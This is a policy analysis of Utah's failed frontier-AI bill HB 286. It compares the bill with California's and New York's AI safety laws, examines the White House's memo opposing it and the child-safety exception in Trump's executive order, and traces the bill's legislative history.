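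In other ways, California's law protects whistleblowers more. It covers an employee who works on risk and reports to a federal authority, which HB 286 did not. It also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a firing, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. HB 286 would have left the burden of proof on the employee, though it offered double back pay.

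HB 286 would have required less of small frontier developers than the other two laws do. In California and New York, every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Tern, the invented company with $100 million in revenue, would have had neither duty under HB 286.

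But Tern could ignore these duties without risking a civil penalty under the California or New York law, because those laws' penalty clauses also cover only large frontier developers. The law firm Davis Polk points out this gap in New York's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The gap in Utah's bill probably came from California's law.

### How much extra work would Utah have added?

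A company that already complied with SB 53 could have reused most of its paperwork. HB 286's public safety plan covers the same ten subjects as California's, in the same order. The summaries of catastrophic risk match too, and the company could have sent Utah much the same quarterly report on internal use. HB 286 would have required a description "in detail", which SB 53 does not, so a vague plan might have needed some rewriting.

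The remaining changes for catastrophic risk are modest:

- The company would have had to report more kinds of incidents, including thefts of weights that hurt nobody.
- It would have had to publish its risk summaries before releasing a model, while California lets it publish them at the same time.
- It would have had to open its anonymous reporting channel to all employees.
- It would have had to meet certain conditions to keep its reports confidential, while California exempts them from its public-records law automatically.

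Andrew Wood of TechNet told the committee that HB 286 went "well beyond" California and New York by adding requirements and accelerating timelines. The bill did add requirements, but his complaint about timelines is weaker, since its deadline for reporting incidents was the same as California's and five times as long as New York's. He may have meant the rule on publishing before release, or the May 6 effective date, which would have given companies only two months after the session to prepare.

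Most of the new work would have come from the rules about children. A company would have had to write another plan and assess even small models that SB 53 does not cover. It would also have had to decide which of a popular chatbot's many conversations with unhappy teenagers counted as incidents, which meant judging whether a human who gave the same answers would have been reckless. The 15-day deadline would have started only when the company discovered an incident, which would have given it some reason not to search thoroughly. But the company could not openly have refused to search, because its plan had to describe how it identified incidents.

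If Utah's additions had required ten full-time employees at $300,000 a year each, they would have cost $3 million a year, or 0.15% of Larch's revenue and 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest company with these duties. Companies of that size could afford it. But $3 million is also three times the maximum fine for a first violation, so the fine alone might not have persuaded them to do the work.

### Do near-identical laws still make a patchwork?

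Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, points out in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) that complying with California's law does not satisfy New York's, even where the two laws require the same thing. A company has to file twice, track two deadlines and deal with two agencies. New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners and fund the office that oversees them. Omaar calls the result a "compliance tax" that takes money away from safety research.

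The argument also applies to Utah. HB 286 would have added another agency without committing it to accept reports written for California. The number of officials grows quickly. In November 2026, New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit separate from the office that registers developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

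Attorneys general and courts in the three states could also interpret the same words differently, for example by disagreeing about what makes a statement "materially" misleading. A company could face three penalties for one mistake. If Larch skipped a safety test that it had promised in all three states, each attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

Omaar also argues that either New York is right to want faster reports and California's law is inadequate, or New York's changes are unnecessary, and that in both cases states are fixing provisional judgments in law. This argument is less convincing because nobody knows yet whether 72 hours or 15 days works better, and trying both is one way to find out. The laws also provide for revision. California's Department of Technology has to review the main definitions every year, and New York's office can recommend changes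 in its annual report. Legislators may ignore the advice, but Congress could also ignore advice about a federal law.

The reply to the patchwork objection is that states have been copying one another to avoid this problem. According to *New York's RAISE Act Signals a Push Toward State-Level AI Safety Standards*, Melissa Faragasso, a lawyer at Cleary Gottlieb, said states were trying not to repeat their experience with consumer privacy, where about 20 of them now enforce their own statutes. Davis Polk advises companies to reuse their California compliance work in New York. Even David Sacks, who had criticized California's law as part of the patchwork, praised Hochul for bringing New York's law closer to California's, Model Republic reported.

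Wiley reads the evidence differently, calling the RAISE Act "another unique state standard" and some of its provisions a marked departure from California's. But none of the three texts seems to require anything that another forbids, so a company could follow the strictest rule on each point, though this would be inconvenient. It could report every incident within 72 hours, use the widest definition of an incident and send the same account to every state.

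Some of the duplication is also avoidable. Narayan proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could make a single filing easier to arrange, though it would not by itself excuse a company from filing in each state. A federal system for reporting incidents could remove more of the duplication, because the California and New York laws both allow state offices to accept such a system in place of their own. No such federal system existed when Davis Polk compared the laws.

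HB 286 would have added little to the patchwork of state laws on catastrophic risk. The patchwork objection is stronger against the bill's rules on children, which would have required a kind of plan and report that SB 53 and the RAISE Act did not. The objection would also be stronger if many more states passed such laws, and legislators in Tennessee and Nebraska had similar bills.

The states' laws may become less similar. California, New York and Utah's sponsor all considered requiring outside checks on companies but dropped the idea, while Illinois included them in SB 315, enacted in 2026, as CSIS notes. New York's AI oversight office can also add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. When Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire in September, she said that the state could require safeguards such as a kill switch, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight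 office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A kill switch requirement was among the most controversial ideas in the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

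## What did the White House do, and what were its reasons?

White House officials privately lobbied Fiefia to drop HB 286, and the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs then opposed it in writing. The White House never explained publicly what it disliked about the bill. The evidence for its likely reasons comes from Utah legislators' remarks, officials' general statements about state AI laws, and a policy document that the White House released two weeks after the bill lapsed.

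### The memo

In a one-sentence memo dated February 12, 2026, with the subject "Opposition to Utah HB 286", the White House called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's "AI Agenda". It did not identify a provision it objected to, propose an amendment or cite any law.

The White House did not cite the December order, which would have given its objection little support. Axios noted that the order requires the administration to identify state laws that are too burdensome, not bills that legislators are still debating.

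Renae Cowley and Frank Pignanelli, two Utah political columnists, wrote that Trump himself had asked Utah's leaders to abandon the bill because it was inconsistent with his order. The memo mentions neither Trump nor the order. The columnists disclosed that they represent companies and organizations with interests in the legislation they discussed.

Reports disagree about the memo's date. The memo is dated February 12, but it does not show when anybody in Utah received it. The law firm Mintz (2026) wrote that the office sent it on February 15, the day Axios broke the story. UPR made a more important mistake by placing the memo a few days before the House circled the bill. The House circled the bill on February 5, a week before the date on the memo, so the memo cannot have caused that postponement.

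Reports also differ on who received the memo. Axios described it as a letter to Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, while NPR reported that it went to Fiefia. The office may have sent it to both.

### The conversations with Fiefia

White House officials spoke with Fiefia several times in the two weeks before February 15 and urged him not to move the bill forward, a source told Axios. If that is right, the lobbying began around the start of February, possibly before the House circled the bill. According to the same source, the administration did not suggest any changes that would make the bill acceptable, and an official said Fiefia could do nothing to make him happy.

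Axios did not name the source or the official, and it is unclear whether the source took part in the conversations. The White House and Cullimore's office did not respond to Axios' requests for comment. Fiefia has confirmed some of this on the record. He thanked the White House for its "engagement" and said the two sides "did not fully align on the path forward". He later said the memo was not a "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*.

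The claim that nothing would satisfy the official rests on the anonymous source. The memo makes it easier to believe, since calling the bill "unfixable" suggests that the office was not seeking amendments.

Fiefia's description of the White House's position changed. In February he told KUER that he did not see the memo as an attempt to shut the bill down and expected a "future partnership". AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) reports that in April he told Republican activists at a campaign event, "The Trump administration is, 'We want zero regulations on AI'". He had reason to be polite in February, when he still had a bill to save, and blunter by April, when he was running for the state Senate. "Zero regulations" was an exaggeration, because the White House had by then published a proposal that would let states keep some rules, including some that protect children.

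### National security

National security was the only specific reason to emerge in Utah. McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Schultz, the House speaker, said he could understand the administration's concerns about states "telling the federal government around what to do on national security", Cabrera reported.

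HB 286 would not have required the federal government to do anything. It excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact published documents to protect national security. The state office could have considered national security before sharing a company's reports with anyone else, and it would have had to omit information that could compromise national security from its annual report.

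A better security argument is that spies could steal the reports HB 286 would have required, though no official is known to have made this argument about Utah. The bill would have given a small state office regular summaries of the dangers that companies saw in their own unreleased models, along with reports of thefts of model weights. Foreign spies would want these documents, and would probably find a state commerce department easier to break into than the Pentagon. Each additional state that collected the same reports would give spies another place to steal them from.

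This is a reasonable worry, but legislators could have addressed it by having companies send the most sensitive reports to a federal agency, or by setting security standards for the office. Blocking Utah's bill would also have done little to keep such information from state governments, because California's law already required similar summaries.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank in Virginia, doubted that security was the real motive. According to KUER, he told NPR that Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen controls on exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China, which Toscano considered a far greater risk than Fiefia's bill. "So they want it both ways," he said. Even if Sacks was inconsistent, the concern about HB 286 could still be valid. It is also unclear whether the concern came from Sacks, since McKell attributed it only to the White House.

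### What officials said about child safety

The White House came closest to answering questions about Utah in late February, after advocates put up billboards attacking Sacks. An unnamed official said the administration supported protecting children and "has never told a State that it cannot enact child safety protections", according to Axios' *Utah billboards call out David Sacks over AI bill* (2026). An official later told NPR much the same thing but did not comment on the memo.

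The wording is careful, because the office had told Utah that it opposed a bill, which is different from telling Utah that it could not pass one. The statement gives no reason for opposing HB 286, but it suggests that the administration wanted people to think its objection had nothing to do with the child protection plan. That would leave the rules for frontier developers as the likely problem.

### The patchwork argument

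Sacks had made the administration's general case against state AI laws in December 2025, a few days before Trump signed his order. In a post on X quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), he described a model that a company develops in one state, trains in another, runs in a third and delivers over the internet. He wrote that this was "clearly interstate commerce", which the framers of the Constitution had intended the federal government to regulate. He warned that fifty sets of often contradictory rules would hold the country back in its race with China.

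Sacks also told Bloomberg that small companies would struggle with "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, made the same point at a congressional hearing in January, according to IAPP.

Most of HB 286's duties applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue, so concern for small companies is a poor reason to oppose it. The bill's provisions on catastrophic risk came mostly from California's law, so contradictory rules were not much of a problem either.

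Sacks had said that he would target only "the most onerous examples of state regulations", Model Republic noted. HB 286 was not one of them. A Tennessee bill, by comparison, would have made it a felony to train an AI model to give users emotional support. But HB 286's mildness may not have mattered much to Sacks. According to MeriTalk, he said that Republican states' proposals generally had a "lighter touch" than Democratic ones, but that everyone seemed "motivated by the imperative to do something on AI" without knowing what to do.

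Sacks also often criticized state laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's, because he thought they would force companies to build "woke AI", but HB 286 contained no rules on discrimination or political bias. An opinion piece in Deseret News (2026) pointed out that the White House had justified its December order by citing "woke" regulation in Democratic states and then put its first significant pressure on a Republican state.

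### The best case for the White House

On March 20, two weeks after HB 286 lapsed, the administration published its proposals for a federal AI law. They are the best available guide to what the office meant by the "AI Agenda", though they do not prove what it was thinking in February.

The proposals ask Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development, which they call "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications", according to the law firms ZwillGen and Alston & Bird (2026). The proposals would also stop states from penalizing developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law, according to another law firm, Steptoe. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that national security agencies acquire the expertise to understand what frontier models can do and plan for the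 risks, in consultation with developers.

These proposals and Sacks's public statements suggest a much better argument than the memo contained. An AI company usually trains one model for the whole country. If Utah makes the company follow a testing plan and the tests take two extra weeks, customers in Ohio wait two extra weeks too. About 1% of Americans live in Utah, and the other 99% cannot vote its legislators out. If delays helped China overtake the United States, every American would be worse off. On this view, Congress should decide how much delay to accept, because it represents the whole country.

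Leaving the matter to the states would give California more say than the others. Sacks argued that Republican states' own AI rules would have "limited effectiveness" because California has more market power and more AI companies. He was discussing rules against political bias, but the point applies to safety too, because a company that has to write a safety plan for California will probably use it everywhere. When Utah's legislators borrow California's rules, they add Republican support to a standard that Democrats wrote and make that standard harder for the administration to replace.

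The timing also mattered because the administration was preparing to ask Congress for preemption again. Axios noted that the California and Utah measures could together set a de facto national standard. Members of Congress from Utah might have wanted to protect their state's law, and companies already complying with several similar state laws might have cared less about a federal one. It would also have been awkward for the White House to attack California for regulating frontier developers while letting Utah do the same.

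This would explain the word "unfixable". If the White House objected to any state regulating frontier developers, Fiefia could not have satisfied it by extending a deadline or reducing a fine, and would have had to remove most of the bill. No official has publicly given this reason, so it remains an inference.

Events in two other states suggest that the White House was objecting to rules for frontier developers. Republicans in Tennessee and Nebraska had introduced transparency bills like those in California and New York. In April, Senator Ken Yager told a Tennessee committee that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion, and that it no longer regulated companies just for being frontier developers but "only chatbots," according to Axios. Nebraska legislators narrowed their bill in the same way. These changes make Model Republic's February conclusion that Sacks and his allies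 were going after "any and all" state AI bills look too strong. But AP reported that the administration's resistance had also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri, so rules for frontier developers may not have been its only concern.

If the anonymous source is right, the White House did not suggest the same cut to Fiefia. One possible reason is that he already had a separate chatbot bill, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, moving through the legislature. Cutting HB 286 down to its chatbot rules would have left him with two bills on much the same subject.

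### Problems with the White House's case

The biggest problem is that Utah had no federal standard to undermine. Congress had already failed twice to agree on preemption, and the White House was asking states to hold off on almost all AI laws until Congress succeeded, though nobody could say how long that would take. Fiefia told NPR that Congress was gridlocked and that its members "not only will not act, they can't act". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, thought a patchwork of state laws was generally bad, but wanted states to keep their power to legislate until there was a strong federal law.

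State AI laws seem at least as likely to prompt Congress to act as to discourage it, though the administration could argue that Congress will never act if states keep filling the gap. Companies that have to follow many state laws have a strong reason to lobby for a federal one, whereas they could wait if they had no rules to follow.

Stopping Utah's bill also did not reduce California's influence. The California law stayed in force, and New York was about to finish its own. If Sacks was worried about Democratic states writing the rules for everyone, he had some reason to want a Republican state to write rules too. Utah could have tested a different approach to child safety, for example, and other Republican states could have copied it.

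Sacks's constitutional argument went too far. HB 286 would not have been unconstitutional merely because it affected companies outside Utah. The Constitution lets Congress regulate interstate commerce, but states can usually regulate products from elsewhere too, unless Congress has stopped them or their rules discriminate against other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though almost all the pork sold in California comes from other states.

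The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the March proposals in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, but wrote that a national policy "need not completely preempt all state laws related to AI systems". Critics thought the administration was offering too little in exchange for replacing state laws. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, told NPR that a federal standard would be better than fifty state ones, but that the White House's version "does not earn the right to replace the good work states are doing".

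### Did the bill regulate development?

If the White House objected to states regulating the development of AI, it matters whether HB 286 did so. Utah's Republican leaders also drew the line at regulating development, because they feared that such rules would drive companies to countries with looser laws, Cabrera reported. Fiefia denied that his bill regulated development. He told the House committee that the bill asked companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe".

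The bill's text does not fit that description well. The Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286* defines catastrophic risk to cover risks from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. "Just tell us" also leaves out a company's duty to follow the plan, even for models that only its own staff used.

Fiefia was right that HB 286 would not have told companies how to build a model. It also would not have punished them for other people's crimes. If a terrorist had used a model to make a weapon, the developer could have been fined for breaking its own safety plan or failing to report the incident, but not for the attack itself. The bill therefore avoided one thing the March proposals would forbid, but it probably did regulate development in the sense that mattered to the White House.

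The dispute is partly about what counts as regulating how companies build AI. A law that makes a construction company publish its safety procedures and follow them affects how the company builds, even if the state never looks at a blueprint. People who think only Congress should have any say in how companies build AI will object to a similar law for AI companies, but those who mainly worry about officials making technical decisions they do not understand have much less reason to object.

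### Critics in Utah

Some people in Utah opposed HB 286 on its merits. State Senator Dan McCay, a Republican whom Fiefia was challenging in a primary, was glad it failed. "It would have driven Utah out of the AI innovation business," he told AP. He also noted that the bill went beyond child safety, since it protected whistleblowers and made companies disclose risks publicly.

McCay was right about the bill's scope, but his prediction is doubtful. HB 286 would have applied to frontier developers both inside and outside Utah, so one in Salt Lake City could not have escaped its duties by moving to Nevada. Most Utah startups would have had no duties under the bill because they do not train frontier models. McCay's argument is stronger as a claim about Utah's reputation. A founder choosing where to open an office might have taken HB 286 as a sign that the state would pass stricter laws later,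 although it is hard to know how many would have stayed away.

The Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Utah, made a more detailed case against the bill. Its statement appeared on February 10, two days before the date on the memo, beneath an online copy of the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286 Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*. Libertas argued that the bill "compels public narratives about internal risk judgments" and backs them with million-dollar penalties. It thought terms such as "severe emotional distress" and "material modification" were too vague for fines of that size. It predicted that companies would protect themselves by updating their products more slowly, filtering anything controversial and restricting what minors could do, or that they might decide Utah was not worth the risk. Teenagers, it argued, could then lose tools that help them with schoolwork or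 their mental health.

The complaint about "material modification" is weak. The phrase determined when a company had to publish a changed safety plan, and a company that was unsure could have published every change. The complaint about "severe emotional distress" is harder to dismiss. Courts already use the idea in lawsuits between people, but they consider one dispute at a time, with evidence from both sides. A chatbot company would have had to apply it to a huge number of conversations with users whose ages it might not know.

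Libertas was probably right that some companies would have become more cautious with teenagers. The bill gave them less reason for caution than Libertas's statement implies, since a bad conversation alone would not have led to a fine. But a report to the state might have become evidence in a lawsuit like the Raine family's, and a company's lawyers might have decided it was safest for the chatbot to refuse to discuss sadness with anyone under 18. That could be a real loss for a teenager with nobody else to talk to.

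Libertas wanted "outcome based" standards instead. Such a law could penalize a company when its chatbot harmed a child, regardless of its paperwork, and in that respect would be tougher than HB 286. It would work better for harm to individual users than for catastrophic risk, because a fine after a biological attack would come too late to protect the victims.

Cowley preferred Utah's existing learning laboratory for AI and thought HB 286 was "not mission-critical this session". But companies choose whether to take part in the laboratory, and a developer with something to hide about its newest model would have little reason to apply.

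## Did the memo conflict with the child-safety exception in Trump's order?

The memo did not violate the December order, because the order's child-safety exception limits only what the White House may propose to Congress. But when Trump signed the order, his AI adviser David Sacks gave a broader assurance that the administration would not push back on states over children's safety. HB 286 included a child protection plan, so its supporters had some reason to think the White House had broken its word.

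### What the order told agencies to do

The order's stated policy is to strengthen American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The full text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal agencies and presidential advisers seven tasks:

| Section | Task | State laws affected | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
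| 3 | The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state laws in court | AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" laws | Existing AI laws | March 11 |
| 5(a) | Commerce makes states with such laws ineligible for some broadband money | Laws on the Commerce list | March 11 |
| 5(b) | All agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their other grants | Conflicting AI laws, including ones a state has yet to pass | None |
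| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models | Conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | Laws that make AI models alter truthful answers | March 11 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers write a proposal for Congress | Conflicting AI laws, except those on child safety and a few other subjects | None |

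The broadband money comes from a $42 billion federal program to extend internet access, mainly in rural areas. Under Section 5(a), a state could lose only the part it does not spend on building networks, and only as far as federal law allows.

The order does not define "onerous", but it requires Commerce to list, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful answers and laws that may force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. Companies have challenged disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them.

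HB 286 mostly imposed duties to publish and report, so a defender of the White House could say that the order had already warned states about bills like it. But that argument would also apply to the bill's child protection plan, which was a compulsory disclosure too. If Utah had passed the bill, Commerce could have listed the plan requirement as an unconstitutional disclosure rule, even though section 8 would have barred the White House from asking Congress to preempt that requirement as long as it was lawful.

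### What the exception limits

Section 8(b) says the proposal to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety. It also protects state laws on data centers, apart from general permitting reforms, and on a state government's own purchase and use of AI. The White House can add other topics.

None of the other sections contains a similar limit. The attorney general could therefore have sued a state over a child-safety law, and Commerce could have put such a law on its list, without violating the order. Utah could not have enforced the exception in court anyway, because under section 9 the order creates no rights enforceable against the federal government.

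Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, explained this soon after the signing in *Tomorrow's Mess*, which the National Education Policy Center republished. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation was not reassured by the exception either, and asked supporters to tell the Justice and Commerce departments that child-safety laws were not overly burdensome.

In *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, agreed that the exception in section 8(b) nominally covers only the proposal to Congress, but read it as a statement of policy for the whole order. She argued that the government did not have enough staff to challenge every state AI law, since states had passed dozens on AI-generated sexual images of children alone, and that suing over children's safety would be terrible politics. She predicted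 that officials would treat the exception as an instruction not to interfere when states regulated chatbots to protect children.

She also expected "big-picture AI governance laws", such as California's, to be the main targets. Her reasoning therefore supports opposing the half of HB 286 that came from California's law and leaving alone the half about children.

### What Sacks promised

A draft of the order that leaked in November 2025 had no exception for child safety. Adding the exception looks like a concession, and an opinion piece in Deseret News described it as a compromise with Trump voters who had objected to the policy. A few days before the signing, Sacks acknowledged that states would still be able to regulate for child safety, according to MRC Free Speech America.

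He went further at the ceremony on December 11, telling Trump that the order provided "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations". But he added, "Kids safety, we're going to protect, we're not pushing back on that," according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*.

Sacks was talking about the order's tools in general, so his assurance covered the lawsuits and funding conditions as well as the proposal to Congress. He also had influence over how agencies would use those tools. Sections 3 through 8 of the order each name his position, special adviser for AI and crypto, usually as someone agencies must consult.

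Many people seem to have taken Sacks at his word. The law firm Fenwick, in *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States*, quoted his remarks and cited section 8(b) as confirmation. The Deseret News piece wrongly claimed that the order's language ruled out using its powers against child-safety rules, although Sacks had said something very close to that.

After talking to governors' offices, Mock wrote that Sacks seemed to have been "deliberately pushing misinformation" about the exception, particularly to Republican governors. Mock did not name the offices or quote what Sacks had told them. A more charitable explanation is that Sacks was describing how the administration planned to use its discretion. Officials often promise not to use a power they legally have, and such a promise can be sincere, but its value depends on whether they keep it.

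### A law or a bill?

The memo opposed a bill that neither chamber had passed, but nearly all of the order's tools apply to laws already enacted. Section 4 refers to "existing" laws. Section 3 is about lawsuits, and federal courts normally refuse to hear challenges to bills that might never pass. A week after the memo, two Republican members of Congress complained to the Commerce secretary about state AI rules. They named Colorado's SB 205 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which governors had already signed, according to the Office of Congressman Gabe Evans.

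Section 5(b) is the exception because it lets agencies consider making grants conditional on a state "not enacting" a conflicting AI law. An agency could in principle have used it to pressure Utah in February, but the memo does not mention grants, and there is no public sign that any agency threatened to withhold them over HB 286. The order's introduction also refers to checking excessive laws "emerging from the States", which could include bills, but it contains no instructions.

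The order's child-safety exception does not cover statements about bills, so critics cannot use it to show that the White House broke a rule by opposing HB 286. The order also gave the Office of Intergovernmental Affairs no role, which means defenders cannot present the memo as enforcement of the order. The office was free to give its opinion of the bill, as anyone else was.

The order may still have made legislators more afraid of that opinion. Utah's session ended on March 6 and Commerce's list wasn't due until March 11, so legislators had to decide on HB 286 before they could learn which laws the administration considered onerous and what a state might lose by having one. Mock had predicted in December that the order's deadlines would discourage legislators during their 2026 sessions, even if courts later found the order unconstitutional.

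### How the administration used the order

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. The attorney general created the task force on January 9, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department is known to have entered two court cases over state AI laws since then, and the AI company xAI had sued first in both.

The first case was in Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order mentions. That law, SB 24-205, required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI sued on April 9, and the Justice Department joined later that month with its own complaint. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion.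 Another firm, Proskauer, thought this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it, Jenner & Block reported. The Justice Department did not tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, Axios, 2026). Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

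The case in Minnesota came closer to child safety. In August 2026, a state law took effect that bars websites, apps and software from letting people use AI to "nudify" images, with penalties of up to $500,000. A company can be liable even if it did not know what a user was doing. xAI had sued in July, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department filed a statement in the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether the judge should block the law.

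The Minnesota law protects adults as well as children, and the department could object to its strict liability without objecting to its purpose. But fake nude pictures are a serious problem for teenagers, and a parent in Minnesota would probably have called this pushing back on kids' safety.

The other agencies did much less. Commerce had not published its list or its broadband rules by late April, and the FTC had not issued its statement, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). An FTC spokesman said then that the statement would come out "very soon". In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, wrote that Commerce had still not published the list or the rules, and neither seems to have appeared since. According to AI Law Wiki, Commerce published the list on March 11 and named the Colorado and California laws in it, but both later accounts contradict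 this.

Without the list, section 5(a) had no laws to apply to, and the FCC's 90-day period could not begin. The two White House advisers did deliver their proposal to Congress on March 20, and it kept the child-safety exception.

In November 2026, the Justice Department created a second, separate AI task force to coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

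The administration made little use of the order's formal tools in its first year, and there is no sign that it used any of them against Utah. It relied more on contacting state legislators directly, which was cheaper and faster than suing. Judges do not review a phone call to a legislator, and the official who makes it does not have to explain publicly why a bill is onerous.

### Did the White House break its word?

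Critics objected to the memo within days. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the administration had given "lip service" to protecting children online and that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way", according to MacKenzie's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*. The Deseret News piece accused the White House of having "reneged" on its compromise. On March 3, more than 50 Republican state legislators cited the exception when they asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026).

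These critics can point out that the child protection plan was a substantial part of HB 286, and the part Fiefia considered stricter. They can also cite the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, which wanted federal law to distinguish "protections, such as child safety and transparency" from ideological rules like Colorado's. HB 286 dealt with both child safety and transparency and contained no ideological rules.

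Defenders of the memo can reply that the White House promised to spare child-safety rules, not whole bills that contained them. If the exception covered any law that dealt partly with children, California could add a page about children to SB 53, its law on frontier models, and the White House could no longer ask Congress to preempt the rest of that law, including its rules on biological weapons. An administration that wanted to override state AI laws is unlikely to have agreed to that. Mintz similarly wrote in *White House AI Policy Update* that the order did not "categorically exempt all state AI laws that invoke child safety rationales".

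The defenders are probably right that the exception should apply to each part of a law separately rather than to the whole. But if the White House had applied it to HB 286 that way, it would have opposed the rules on catastrophic risk and left the child protection plan alone. Instead, the White House rejected the entire bill in its memo, apparently without offering Fiefia a narrower one.

This would have been easy to fix. The bill set out its duties on children separately, so Fiefia could have removed the rules on catastrophic risk and still had a bill about chatbots and children. If he had refused, the White House could have truthfully said that it had offered to leave the child-safety rules alone.

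Events in other states help the defenders more. The Tennessee bill kept moving after its sponsor took the White House's suggestion and limited it to chatbots, as legislators in Nebraska did with theirs. Fiefia's separate chatbot bill also kept advancing in Utah after the memo, though it later fell three votes short in the Senate. The White House would have had little reason to suggest a bill limited to protecting children from chatbots if it had been determined to stop states from doing so. Carson's claim that Sacks would steamroll any law in the industry's way therefore looks exaggerated.

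The Tennessee amendments show that the administration could accept chatbot rules in April, but they are weaker evidence of what it wanted when it wrote the Utah memo in February. By April, the White House had faced two months of criticism over Utah and had published a proposal that spared child-safety laws, so it may have offered a deal that it had not considered earlier.

Sacks had said that the administration would protect kids' safety and not push back on it. Legislators who relied on that would not have expected the White House to oppose a child protection plan because of what else was in the bill. By that standard, the White House broke the assurance with its memo, though less cynically than the critics claimed, since the plan was probably not its target. The office could have kept the assurance by adding a sentence that offered to drop its opposition if Fiefia removed the rules on catastrophic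 risk.

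## Why did the bill fail?

The House postponed HB 286 on February 5 and did not take it up again by March 3, its usual deadline for considering its own members' bills. The White House memo came a week later, so it did not cause the postponement, but it may be one reason the House never returned to the bill.

### The legislative record

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 | Fiefia's bill has its first reading in the House |
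| January 27 | A House committee adopts the first substitute and recommends it, 8–0, with two members absent |
| January 28 | The House accepts the committee's report and puts the bill on its calendar |
| February 5 | The House begins debate on the bill, then circles it |
| February 12 | Date on the White House memo |
| March 3 | The bill goes back to the House Rules Committee |
| March 6 | The House strikes the bill's enacting clause and files it |

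The account of the House actions comes from PRIA's copy of the legislature's record. Better Utah, an advocacy group that tracks bills, lists the same steps from February 5 onward. The committee's official report to the speaker (Utah House of Representatives, 2026) confirms the January 27 vote.

That vote made the bill look more likely to pass than it was. Fiefia sat on the committee and voted for his own bill. Seven witnesses supported it and two opposed it: Andrew Wood of TechNet and May Kennedy of the Abundance Institute. Representative Colin Jack, one of the two members absent for the vote, voted on the items just before and after HB 286, according to the Utah Legislature's minutes. He may have been avoiding the vote, but legislators also step out of meetings for other reasons.

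The bill reached its third reading, the stage at which the House debates and votes on a bill, on February 5. A bill needs votes from 38 of the 75 members to pass. Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill before the debate reached a vote. Under the Utah Legislature's *House Floor Procedures*, only a circled bill's House sponsor can move to bring it back, and a majority of the members present must agree.

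Circling is often harmless. The Senate circled HB 276, a bill on deepfakes, twice on March 4 and passed it the same day. So when the House circled HB 286 on February 5, nobody watching could have known that the bill was finished. Fiefia could have asked for it back on any day the House met over the next four weeks, but there is no record that he did. He may have counted votes and found too few. He also had two other technology bills that needed the leaders' goodwill, and forcing a vote he expected to lose could have damaged it.

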